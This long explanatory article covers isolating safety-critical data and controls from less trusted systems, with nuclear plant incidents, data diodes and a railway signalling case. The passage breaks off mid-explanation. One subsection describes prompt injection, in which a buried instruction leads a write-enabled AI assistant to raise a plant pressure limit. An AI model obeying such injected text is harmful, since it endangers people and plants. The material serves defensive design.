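# How Safety-Critical Data and Controls Become Reachable from Less Trusted Systems, and How They Are Isolated

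## What an unrated connection is and what can separate two systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, wreck equipment or do other serious damage. Engineers build such systems to demanding standards, but people then connect them to other systems, usually for good reason. For example, a chemical plant might have a database of safety limits, such as the pressure at which a valve must open or the temperature at which a heater must cut out. A technician's maintenance laptop can reach the database because the limits must be updated when the plant changes. A reporting server copies the limits every night for a management dashboard, and an AI assistant has access so that engineers can ask about the plant in plain English. The plant's engineers spent months checking the database and the controller that reads it. Nobody checked the laptop, the server or the assistant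 nearly as thoroughly, yet all three can reach the safety limits.

How dangerous this is depends on what each of the three can do once it gets there, and on what stops it from doing more. Functional safety and computer security have both worked on the problem, mostly separately. Functional safety deals with equipment that has to act correctly when a process goes wrong, and computer security deals with who may read or change what. Describing such a connection properly takes some vocabulary from both fields.

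### Assurance levels

An assurance level measures how thoroughly someone has shown that a system does its job correctly. The best-known scale is the safety integrity level, or SIL, in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four levels, with SIL 4 the highest (IEC, 2022). Strictly, a SIL applies to a safety function, meaning a specific job, although people in the industry also talk about "a SIL 2 controller". IEC's example of a safety function is opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The sensor, the logic and the valve have to meet the level together.

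Each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives the bands for functions that seldom have to act. These bands use the average probability that a function fails when needed, and the risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

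| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80, which is SIL 1 in the table, would reduce a plant's fatal accidents from about one in 10 years to about one in 800 years.

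These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 61508 Association works through an example of a pressure protection system with three pressure transmitters, of which two must agree, and two valves, either of which is enough. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A more careful allowance for faults that affect several transmitters at once lowers it to 717. Allowing for hidden faults that the yearly test misses lowers it further to 295, given that the test finds 90% of them in the transmitters and 85% in the valves. The system is still SIL 2, but its calculated risk reduction factor has fallen by more than half with no change to the hardware.

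The calculation includes transmitters, logic and valves, but no laptop or reporting server. If one of those changes the limit from 2.6 bar to 26, the vessel can burst even though every component in the calculation works perfectly. The calculation covers random hardware failures. IEC puts software errors, human error, maintenance and modification in a separate category, systematic failures, and says their importance was the reason SILs were invented. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which traced 20% of them to changes after commissioning and another 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, but people typically plug in new devices during those phases.

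A safety limit is also data, and engineers have tended not to treat data as their responsibility. In *Data Integrity*, Faulkner (2004) reviewed the literature, surveyed industrial practice and found that in many cases nobody applied hazard analysis to data as they did to other components. This neglect perpetuates itself, because the importance of data stays hidden when it has no integrity requirement. Developers often assumed that changing the data could not affect the safety of the system, which Faulkner considers almost certainly wrong unless the system was designed that way. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2025) still has to argue for making data a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, and cites ships that ran aground and patients who received too much radiation after mistakes in data or its use.

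### Unrated connections

The database in the plant is a protected resource, meaning a data store or control function whose corruption, loss or misuse could cause serious harm. The laptop, the server and the assistant are auxiliary systems. They support, test, monitor or report on the protected resource, and are built to a lower assurance level. A path to a protected resource is an unrated connection if nobody has assessed the path to the level the resource requires. The term is descriptive and does not come from IEC 61508 or any other standard.

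An unrated connection may be sound, with a password, encryption and a careful owner, but it lacks evidence that it is. IEC 61508 puts a rough number on a similar lack of evidence in ordinary control systems, meaning those not designed to the standard. A safety analysis may not claim that such a system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must have a dangerous failure rate at least a hundred times lower. A reporting server is not a control system, but the same reasoning applies. If the server can rewrite the limit that a SIL 3 function depends on, nobody can justify claiming the SIL 3 figure for the two together.

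Most of these connections start as conveniences. A supplier needs access to give support. A test team connects its rig to live data because the copy is out of date. Managers want reports. A maintenance contractor prefers logging in from the office to driving four hours to the site. Two teams share a password, or one program's credentials sit in a file that another program can read.

Read-only access is often harmless, but a system that only reads data can still matter to safety. One question in NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook page on deciding which software is safety-critical, is whether the software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions. A reporting server meets that test once an operator uses its dashboard to decide whether to shut down. NASA also tells its software assurance staff to check that a design logically isolates safety-critical elements and data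 from everything else. Ordinary control equipment can also affect safety indirectly. HSE's *Control systems* explains that when this equipment fails, the safety system may have to act more often, which gives it more chances to fail.

### Biba's integrity model

The obvious way to keep bad data in less trusted systems from reaching more trusted ones is to forbid the transfer. Kenneth Biba worked out how to do this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Earlier military models had dealt with leaked secrets, but Biba's dealt with sabotage. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes, which many unimportant programs have good reason to read but which the army's logistics depend on in a national emergency. A single secrecy label cannot specify that nearly everyone should be able to read the database and nearly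 no one should be able to change it.

The model has subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which are stores of information. Every subject and every object has an integrity level, written il. Under what Biba named the strict integrity policy, two rules govern access to data:

- No reading from lower integrity: a subject may read an object only if il(subject) ≤ il(object).
- No writing to higher integrity: a subject may modify an object only if il(object) ≤ il(subject).

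Together, the reading and writing rules guarantee that information never reaches an object with a higher integrity level than the one it started in, however many programs it passes through. Suppose information passes from object o₁ through subject s₁ to object o₂, then through s₂ to o₃, and so on up to oₙ₊₁. At each step the reading rule gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), and the writing rule gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ). Combining these inequalities gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

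The purpose of the writing rule is obvious, but the reading rule is easy to forget. Biba compares the danger from writes to a knife attack and the danger from reads to poisoned food. Blocking writes does not protect a safety controller that fetches a settings file from the reporting server every morning, because the controller itself does the reading.

The model also restricts requests between programs. One subject may invoke another only if the other's level is no higher than its own. The model treats invocation as a special case of modification because a request changes the state of the program that receives it. If the AI assistant asks a trusted program to change a limit, that counts much the same as changing the limit directly.

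MITRE acknowledges a major drawback of the strict policy, which is that many objects become unreadable to programs that might need them. In the plant, a new limit can only come from a subject at the database's own level, so either someone does the work of raising the laptop to that level or the strict policy has to be relaxed somewhere. Biba describes two looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but if it reads something at a lower level, its own level drops to match. A program can lose the access it needs for its own work this way, and only restarting it fixes the problem. Under the "ring" policy, programs may also read anything and they keep their levels, but each one has to validate what it reads. Much everyday engineering resembles the ring policy, though the quality of the validation varies widely.

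Even the strict policy does not remove the need to trust programs. Purdue's lecture notes on the model, *Integrity*, point out that a program can write bad data without reading anything, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. The guarantee also depends on how well people assign the levels. Biba based his levels on the damage that sabotage could do and on how far the authorities trust a person, so they are not SILs and the model gives no failure probability. Ranking the plant's systems by SIL and then applying Biba's rules is therefore only an analogy, though a useful one.

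### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Biba's rules govern which way information may flow, but not how much access a particular program needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), published two years before Biba's rules, addresses that question among other subjects. It presents eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

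Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The reporting server only needs to read a few tables. If its database account can also write to them because write access was the default, any bug or intruder can use that access. Saltzer and Schroeder add that least privilege leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

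Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The principle also applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A controller that checks every command during production but accepts anything from a technician's laptop during maintenance does not have complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.

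They add that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes are then easier to notice. The modern form is the allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations with everything else refused. If someone leaves a legitimate operation off an allowlist, a user will soon complain, but if someone leaves a dangerous operation off a list of forbidden ones, the system allows it and ordinary use may never reveal the error.

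All these protections can be in place and still fail when a program acts for two parties at once. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a valid licence, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

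The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX. The check did not consider on whose behalf the compiler was writing. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to name those. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to edit the compiler for each new sensitive file. He concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep the two kinds of authority separate.

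Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket", a reference that both identifies an object and proves the right to use it. The compiler gets a capability for its statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the family of properties Biba sought. Biba's rule on invocation would also have prevented the accident, but only by stopping less trusted customers from running the compiler at all.

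### Agents, tools and tokens

An AI assistant with access to a database is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that its instructions are in ordinary language. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as running a query, sending an email or deleting a file.

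Many tools use a token, a string that gives its holder access to a service. The token's scope is the set of operations it permits. Tokens resemble capabilities, but people often issue them with a much wider scope than the task requires, and anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary token can use it.

A permission boundary is the set of operations a program is authorized to perform, provided that something outside the program checks them. An instruction telling a model not to delete anything is therefore not a permission boundary. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. The operating system typically enforces these limits.

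Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads and treats as an instruction. Someone can inject such text by writing a document that the agent will open, without having any access to the agent or the plant.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue that such agents are confused deputies "by construction". Their example is an assistant whose only task is to summarise an email, which doesn't require tools that send, forward or delete messages. If those tools are available while it reads an attacker's message, safety depends entirely on the model not following the attacker's text. They would withhold the risky tools until there is trusted evidence of authorisation, but report that this defence fails if injected text can forge that evidence.

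In the plant, the equivalent would be a supplier's bulletin with a buried instruction to raise the limit on a certain vessel to 26 bar. An assistant with a read-only token might repeat this to an engineer, which is already a problem. If the token also allows writing, the assistant could send the database a well-formed request with valid credentials, and the database would change the limit. The request would pass every check on the database side, as happened at Tymshare.

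### Zones, conduits and the Purdue levels

Plant engineers usually draw these boundaries on a network diagram. The usual terms come from IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. The plant's owner assesses the risk to each zone, sets a protection target for it and decides what each conduit may carry. Safety equipment should be in a separate zone from other equipment. If that is impossible, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related.

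IEC 62443 also has security levels from 1 to 4, which are easy to confuse with SILs. The security levels describe what a zone is protected against, from accidental or casual misuse at level 1 to skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. A zone at security level 2 has no particular relation to a safety function at SIL 2.

The older Purdue levels come from a reference architecture that Theodore Williams and colleagues developed at Purdue University around 1990. They sort equipment by its role in running a plant. In the usual diagram, level 0 is the physical process, level 1 is the controllers that act on it directly, level 2 is the operators' supervisory systems, level 3 is the management of the site's production, and level 4 is the business network. Many diagrams put a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 so that office computers never communicate directly with the plant.

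A Purdue level gives a machine's function, and a zone groups machines that need the same protection. An ordinary controller and a safety controller can therefore both be at level 1 but belong in different zones. Neither scheme measures how well the equipment is built.

The maintenance laptop is awkward for both because it moves. It may be used for email in the office on Monday and plugged into a controller on Tuesday. An AI assistant in a supplier's data centre may not appear on the plant's diagram, even though its token gives it direct access to the database. In these terms, an unrated connection is often a conduit that nobody drew, or one that somebody drew as read-only without checking. The strictest conduit is a one-way link, which lets data leave the protected side but lets nothing back in.

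### Procedural barriers and automatic isolation

A boundary drawn on a diagram separates two systems only if something enforces it. A procedural barrier holds only while people, or an agent given instructions, follow a rule, such as scanning a laptop before connecting it or asking the shift manager before changing a limit. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a rule a "prescript" and see some value in it, because it makes a person stop and consider whether the access is necessary. With automatic isolation, hardware or software enforces the separation whatever the people or programs on either side do.

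A small calculation shows how differently the two fail. All the numbers in it are illustrative, and none comes from a real plant. Suppose people break the rule once in every 1,000 crossings, so that p = 0.001. The chance that they follow it on every one of n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a crew handles one crossing each working day and gets it right 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one breach is about 22% over a year, or about 250 crossings, and about 63% over four years, or 1,000 crossings.

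An automatic barrier is not subject to fatigue, but a configuration mistake can leave it open at every crossing until somebody notices. Safety hardware can also have faults that go unnoticed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* states that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure grows with time, which is why plants run proof tests, periodic checks meant to reveal hidden faults. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and a test every T years finds them, a fault lasts T/2 years on average before discovery, so the barrier is open for a fraction of time equal to about λT/2. This is the 61508 Association's formula for a single channel, with repair times left out.

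Suppose someone misconfigures the barrier once every 50 years, so λ = 0.02 per year. A breach here means a crossing with no working barrier in place. Whether it causes harm depends on what crosses.

| Barrier (illustrative figures) | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Average number of breaches per year |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, broken once in 1,000 crossings | 22% | 0.25 |
| Automatic, tested once a year | about 2% | 2.5 |
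| Automatic, tested every week | about 2% | 0.05 |

The automatic barrier is far more likely to get through the year without a breach. But if it is tested only once a year, it lets through ten times as many unprotected crossings on average, because its rare failures last about six months. With these numbers, the two let through equally many on average when the barrier is tested about every five weeks. The test must attempt a forbidden write and confirm that the barrier refuses it, since ordinary use almost never does this.

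The formula for the procedure is too optimistic because it treats every crossing as independent, whereas real lapses cluster. A shortcut that works once can become everyone's habit within days, and p is then far above 0.001. If only instructions restrain an agent, p can also depend on an adversary, who can keep rewording injected text until one version works. Even without an adversary, an agent that queries a database all day could make 1,000 crossings in a day, which took the maintenance crew four years. If p is still 0.001, the chance of a breach over those crossings is the same 63%.

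## Nuclear plants: the Davis-Besse worm of 2003 and the Hatch shutdown of 2008

In January 2003 a computer worm spread into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and for several hours the operators lost two of the computer systems that show them the plant's condition. In March 2008 a reactor at the Hatch plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated a computer on the business network. The worm spread at random and the engineer was doing routine work, so neither incident was an attack on a nuclear plant. The safety systems worked both times, but an unrated connection let problems on an office network reach equipment that the operators relied on.

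### Davis-Besse

The worm, usually called Slammer, exploited a flaw in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program. A single packet of 376 bytes, sent to port 1434 on an unpatched server, overflowed an area of the program's memory and made the server run the worm's code. The server then sent the same packet to randomly chosen addresses. Slammer travelled over UDP, a protocol in which a computer sends a packet without first opening a connection or waiting for an answer.

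FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, had a firewall that blocked this traffic. In August 2003 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) sent other plants an information notice explaining how the worm got around it. A consultant that supplied an application to FirstEnergy had connected its own network to the company's corporate network over a T1 line, a leased digital circuit. The line connected behind the firewall, so its traffic bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server, crossed the T1 line, spread to corporate servers that had port 1434 open, and then reached the plant network. FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks only after the incident.

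The consultant obviously knew about the line, and somebody at FirstEnergy must have allowed it. But SecurityFocus (2003) reported that plant personnel believed a firewall protected the network. In February 2002, an NRC security order had warned plants about external connections that bypassed their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) described those engineers as responsible for the T1 line, though NRC's notice does not assign responsibility for it to anyone. After the infection, FirstEnergy required its network staff to document every external connection, which suggests that they had no complete list before.

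The engineers had not heard about the software patch either. Microsoft had released it on 10 July 2002, more than six months earlier.

On the morning of 25 January, the worm's traffic began to slow the site's computers. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS), which shows the most important safety readings on one screen. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Slammer existed only in memory, so shutting down the infected server removed it. Staff then disconnected the server from the site network, patched it and reconnected it.

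The SPDS had an analogue backup, which Poulsen reported was unaffected. The plant's control and protection functions were also unaffected. NRC acknowledged that the losses burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant. In a statement that Poulsen quoted, NRC said its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or to have "send-only communication" with them.

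The plant had also been offline since early 2002, when workers found a 6-by-5-inch hole in the reactor head, and the reactor contained no fuel by the time of the infection. The operators therefore had no chain reaction to control and no core to cool, although used fuel in a storage pool still needs cooling. In a letter to the NRC, Edward Markey, a member of Congress, wrote that future worms would not be "polite enough to attack only defueled plants" and asked what would have happened if the reactor had been at power (Markey, 2003).

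On 7 March 2008, emergency-response displays at Unit 4 of Turkey Point in Florida stopped updating while the reactor was at full power, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). Rebooting them did not help, but the reactor stayed at full power, so losing a display doesn't necessarily force a shutdown. The loss matters much more if something else goes wrong at the same time and the operators have to piece the situation together from separate instruments. The safety parameter display system (SPDS), which regulators required after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, is meant to spare them that work.

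The other incident was at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where two pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor failed in August 2006 and the unit shut down. Investigators found that a flood of data on the plant's internal control network had locked up the pump controllers. Excess traffic can evidently stop machinery as well as blank displays like those at Davis-Besse. Klein (2007), in *NRC Response to May 15, 2007, Questions Regarding the Cyber-Security Posture*, told Congress that NRC had not conclusively determined the source of the flood, though the plant had corrected a credible cause and the safety systems had functioned as designed.

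NRC found that FirstEnergy had not violated any requirement. Markey asked whether this suggested that the requirements were inadequate, since a worm could get past the firewall and disable monitoring systems without a violation. He also objected that NRC took seven months to issue its notice. According to CBS News, NRC said that FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the disruption, but Poulsen reported that a FirstEnergy official had already e-mailed NRC about it in April.

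### Hatch

The computer at Hatch was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. On 7 March 2008, a Southern Company engineer installed an update on it. According to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), the software was designed to synchronise data between the computer and the control system. When the updated computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. Unit 2 then shut down for 48 hours.

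Synchronisation keeps two copies of the same data in agreement, and it can run in one direction or both. If the control system only sends data to the business computer, rebooting the business computer is harmless, because the control system replaces any data lost. If each system copies changes from the other, a reboot that clears the data on the business computer will also clear it on the control system.

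Accounts differ on what happened next. Krebs wrote that the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in cooling water. But the plant's own report to NRC, filed that afternoon, describes an actual drop. The reactor lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water it boils into steam. The operators measure the water level from a reference point called instrument zero:

| Water level in the reactor | What happened |
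|---|---|
| 3 inches above zero | The safety system shut the reactor down |
| 35 inches below zero | Two backup systems started pumping in water |
| about 60 inches below zero | Lowest level reached |
| about 150 inches below zero | Top of the fuel, still under about 90 inches of water at the lowest point |

The plant had not yet found the cause of the feedwater loss when it filed this report. The two accounts are consistent if the reset disrupted the equipment that supplies the feedwater, so that the flow stopped and the water level actually fell. This explanation is an inference, but a business computer that monitored chemistry could plausibly have been connected to that equipment, because plants purify the water before returning it to the reactor.

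The two accounts lead to different judgments of how well the safety system was separated. In Krebs's, bad data from an office computer misled the safety system. In the one that better fits the plant's report, the office computer disturbed ordinary control equipment, and the properly separated safety system responded to a correct reading. The control equipment's failure meant that the safety system had to work on an extra occasion, a problem HSE warned about for such equipment in general. The safety system did not work perfectly at Hatch, where the flow from one of the two backup systems, high-pressure coolant injection, oscillated until the operators took manual control. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that every automatic shutdown challenges the safety systems in this way, and put the cost of replacement electricity at about $1 million a day.

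While looking for cyber vulnerabilities, Southern Company's technicians had discovered that certain computers on the corporate and control networks communicated in both directions, but they had not yet fixed this. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised data in both directions, or that a reboot on one side would force a reset on the other.

At Davis-Besse, a complete list of external connections would probably have exposed the problem, because a line that ends behind the firewall is in the wrong place. At Hatch, the list would have shown a monitoring link that was supposed to be there, so someone would also have had to ask what the monitoring computer could change. The people who knew about the return path had not told the engineer installing the update. Passwords and virus scanners would not have helped, since the engineer was authorised and the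 software was legitimate. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by physically removing all network connections between the affected servers.

### The US separation and cyber rules

NRC had required separation long before either incident, but mainly for safety equipment. Its regulations incorporate the 1991 edition of the engineering standard IEEE 603, although reactors as old as those at Davis-Besse and Hatch may follow a predecessor, IEEE 279. Under IEEE 603, no credible failure in other equipment may prevent a safety system from doing its job. Where the two connect, an isolation device must stop faults from crossing. That device counts as part of the safety system, so a designer can't protect a reactor's shutdown system with an ordinary office firewall. Equipment that does both safety and non-safety work also counts as safety equipment.

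In 2009 NRC staff issued ISG-04, guidance on digital communications that applies the same idea to data. A separate processor should handle communications, so that the one performing the safety function never waits for a reply from outside or accepts an interruption. Otherwise a flood of traffic like Slammer's could slow the safety function.

By these standards, the separation held at Davis-Besse and apparently at Hatch. But the SPDS at Davis-Besse and the feedwater supply at Hatch were not formally safety systems, so IEEE 603 did not require the same protection for them, which helps explain why NRC found no violation.

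NRC closed much of this gap in March 2009 with a cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54. The rule requires plants to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting systems whose compromise would harm those functions, against cyber attack. Emergency preparedness alone is broad enough to include displays like the SPDS. In 2010 NRC's commissioners decided that the rule also covers equipment on the power-generating side of a plant if it bears on radiological safety. Licensees took this to include equipment that could cause an unplanned shutdown, as the feedwater supply did at Hatch.

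The rule addresses attacks, and no attack caused the Hatch shutdown. But a barrier that stops an intruder from writing to a control system will also stop a colleague's faulty update, as long as the barrier doesn't depend on recognising malice.

*Regulatory Guide 5.71*, which the NRC published in 2010 and revised in February 2023 as Revision 1, describes one acceptable way to comply. It divides a plant's computer systems into five levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the Purdue levels. Level 4 holds the systems that most need protection, and level 0 is the public side. Data may flow only outwards from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, and a system at a lower level may not start communication with one at a higher level. The guide is not binding, and most operating plants based their plans on a similar template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.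 The plants had until the end of 2012 to install one-way devices, and most had until 2017 to complete the rest of their cybersecurity programmes.

With a one-way device in place, the business computer at Hatch could still have received chemical data, but its reset could not have reached the control system. At Davis-Besse, a one-way device between the corporate and plant networks would have stopped Slammer even with the T1 line in place. But if the consultant had run the line straight into the plant network, the worm would have bypassed the device just as it bypassed the firewall.

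### How a one-way link works

A firewall filters packets with software, so a bad rule or a bug can let traffic through in both directions. A one-way link, also called a data diode, has no hardware for sending data back. In the usual design, a circuit board on the protected side has a light source but no light detector. A single optical fibre connects it to a board on the other side, which has a detector but no light source. The receiving board cannot send a signal back through the fibre, even if its software is badly configured.

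Ordinary network equipment is designed for two-way links. Many fibre-optic network cards shut a link down if they detect no incoming light, so anyone building a one-way link from standard parts has to shine a light into the sender's unused receiving port. That light must not carry any data from the less trusted side. Purpose-built one-way devices avoid the problem.

Most network software also needs replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and database queries, opens a connection with three messages: a request from the first computer, an acceptance from the second, and a confirmation from the first. The acceptance can't cross a one-way link, so the connection never opens. Even if the connection did open, the sender would wait for acknowledgements and eventually time out.

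Proxies solve this by holding a normal conversation on each side. Suppose that managers want readings from a plant's historian, the database that records temperatures, pressures and flows over time:

1. A proxy on the protected side connects to the historian over TCP, like any other client, and collects the new readings.
2. It packs them into numbered frames with checksums and sends the frames across the fibre without waiting for a response.
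3. A proxy on the receiving side uses the numbers and checksums to detect missing or damaged frames, then rebuilds the readings.
4. It writes them to a second historian on the business network, and the managers query that copy.

The managers' queries never reach the plant. The link enforces both Biba's reading rule and his writing rule at this boundary, because nothing can pass through it from a less trusted system to a protected one, whether the protected system requests it or the less trusted system sends it. The link does not keep the readings secret, since its purpose is to let them out.

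Without acknowledgements, the receiving proxy can detect that frame 5,012 is missing but cannot request it again. To compensate, the sender may transmit everything more than once. For example, a link that sends 1,000 frames a second and loses one in a million will lose about 86 a day. If it sends each frame twice and the losses are independent, it will lose both copies of a frame only about once in 32 years. But losses are often not independent. If the receiving proxy is down for ten minutes, it misses both copies of everything sent in that time unless the second copy comes much later. Somebody on the protected side then has to send the missing data again.

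The sender also can't detect whether its data is arriving. If the link fails, the managers' dashboard may keep showing the last values it received, which look normal. Designers therefore add timestamps and a regular "still alive" message so that the receiving side can raise an alarm when the data stops.

A one-way link protects the plant from the less trusted network only if it carries data out of the plant. Slammer needed only one UDP packet and no reply, so a bare one-way link into the plant could have carried it.

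An outward-only link also prevents remote repair. A supplier can diagnose a fault from copied readings at its office, but it can't log in to restart a program, change a setting or install a patch. The plant can add a temporary inbound connection for such work, but it then relies on people to close it afterward.

### Portable media and maintenance laptops

Someone therefore has to bring in patches and new settings by hand, on a USB stick or a maintenance laptop. Critics of isolation object that this is another connection, and a badly monitored one. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is a good example because it could spread on USB sticks and so did not need an outside network connection.

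A one-way link makes crossings much rarer, although, as the objection says, it doesn't isolate a plant completely. A worm can attempt to cross a live network connection many times a second, whereas a technician might bring in an update once a month. At the earlier illustrative rate of one lapse in 1,000 crossings, monthly visits carry about a 1.2% chance of a breach over a year, compared with 22% for a crossing every working day. The link also prevents an outside attacker from sending commands over the network to malware that has already got in. It can't stop malware that carries all its instructions with it, as Stuxnet largely did, from acting on them.

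US plants must control portable devices as part of their cyber programmes, typically by scanning USB sticks at a dedicated station and keeping maintenance laptops that never connect to the internet or leave the site. Most of these barriers are procedural. Scanning for malware would not have flagged the update at Hatch, because the update was not malware.

For safety systems, ISG-04 adds some automatic isolation: a maintenance workstation should be able to change only one of the redundant safety divisions at a time, and a disconnected cable or a key switch should physically enforce this limit. NRC staff do not accept a disconnection that relies on software. A bad setting can then reach one division while the others still hold the old value, which gives the plant a chance to find the mistake in testing before a technician repeats it in the next division. But the switch doesn't check whether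 a setting is correct, so a wrong value that is on the technician's work order for every division will eventually reach them all.

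## Railway signalling: the speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian line in 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed limits meant to protect people at seven level crossings. One train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, but no accident resulted. The signalling computer had lost the limits when it restarted the night before, but the signallers' screen still showed all seven in force.

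An outward-only link like those at US nuclear plants could not have isolated this computer, because it needed safety data from a system with a lower assurance level. The designers knew this and relied on the signallers to check that the data had arrived. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's final report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), gives the fullest explanation of why the signallers' check failed.

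### In-cab signalling and temporary speed restrictions

Drivers on a conventional railway follow signals and signs beside the track. In 2011 Network Rail, the infrastructure owner, replaced the signals on the Cambrian lines with a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train a movement authority by radio, which gives it permission to travel along a particular stretch of track and includes the maximum speeds. A screen in the cab shows the driver the current speed and the limit, and equipment on the train supervises the speed automatically.

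A temporary speed restriction lowers the limit at one place for a short time, for example because of a track defect. On a conventional line, signs warn the driver, and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. The Cambrian lines have no such signs, so a restriction has to reach the driver through the movement authority.

All seven restrictions were at level crossings where people could not see approaching trains early enough. Where a person would have ten seconds' warning of a train travelling at 30 km/h, they would have less than four seconds at 80 km/h.

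Network Rail had imposed the restrictions between 2014 and 2016, although a temporary restriction should not normally last more than six months. It had not made them permanent because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings. Their temporary status mattered because the signalling computer stored permanent and temporary limits differently.

### Where the restriction data was stored

The signalling computer, called the Radio Block Centre (RBC), composes the movement authorities. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a support system called GEST (*poste de gestion des signalisations temporaires*). GEST consists of a terminal on the operating floor, a server and a standby server. It sends the restrictions to the RBC, which includes them in its messages to trains.

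The RBC kept the track layout and permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory, but it kept the temporary speed restrictions in volatile memory, so a restart erased them. GEST had its own copy of the temporary restrictions in a database on disk and was supposed to resend them whenever it detected that the RBC had restarted.

These restarts, called rollovers, happened 10 to 12 times a year. The RBC restarts itself when it detects conflicting movement authorities or another exceptional event. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a section of its route that it had already released and the RBC had since given to another train. The RBC restarted, as designed.

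No train receives a movement authority during a rollover, so the restart itself is safe. Trains are at risk afterwards if the RBC resumes issuing authorities with data missing. That night GEST sent no speed restrictions, and the RBC resumed issuing authorities as if none were in force.

### Why the data did not load and the screen still looked right

The GEST server's program is divided into threads, parts that run side by side. Three of them handled the restrictions:

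- The Supervision thread exchanged data with the signallers' terminal.
- The RBC Comm DATA thread exchanged data with the RBC.
- The Operation thread passed data between the other two, and compared the restrictions the RBC reported with those the signallers had entered.

The Operation thread had stopped, and nothing monitored it. The other two threads tested their links every half second and would have raised an alarm if a link had failed, but both links were working.

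The most likely cause, according to RAIB, was a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction in two forms. One gave its location in kilometres, for the signallers, and the other gave its distance from the nearest group of track transponders, for the RBC. Both forms carried the same identity, such as TSR01. When one server took over from the other, its Operation thread read the database and matched the two forms by identity. In laboratory tests, the thread stopped if it could not find a matching pair. The failure would then have happened in three steps:

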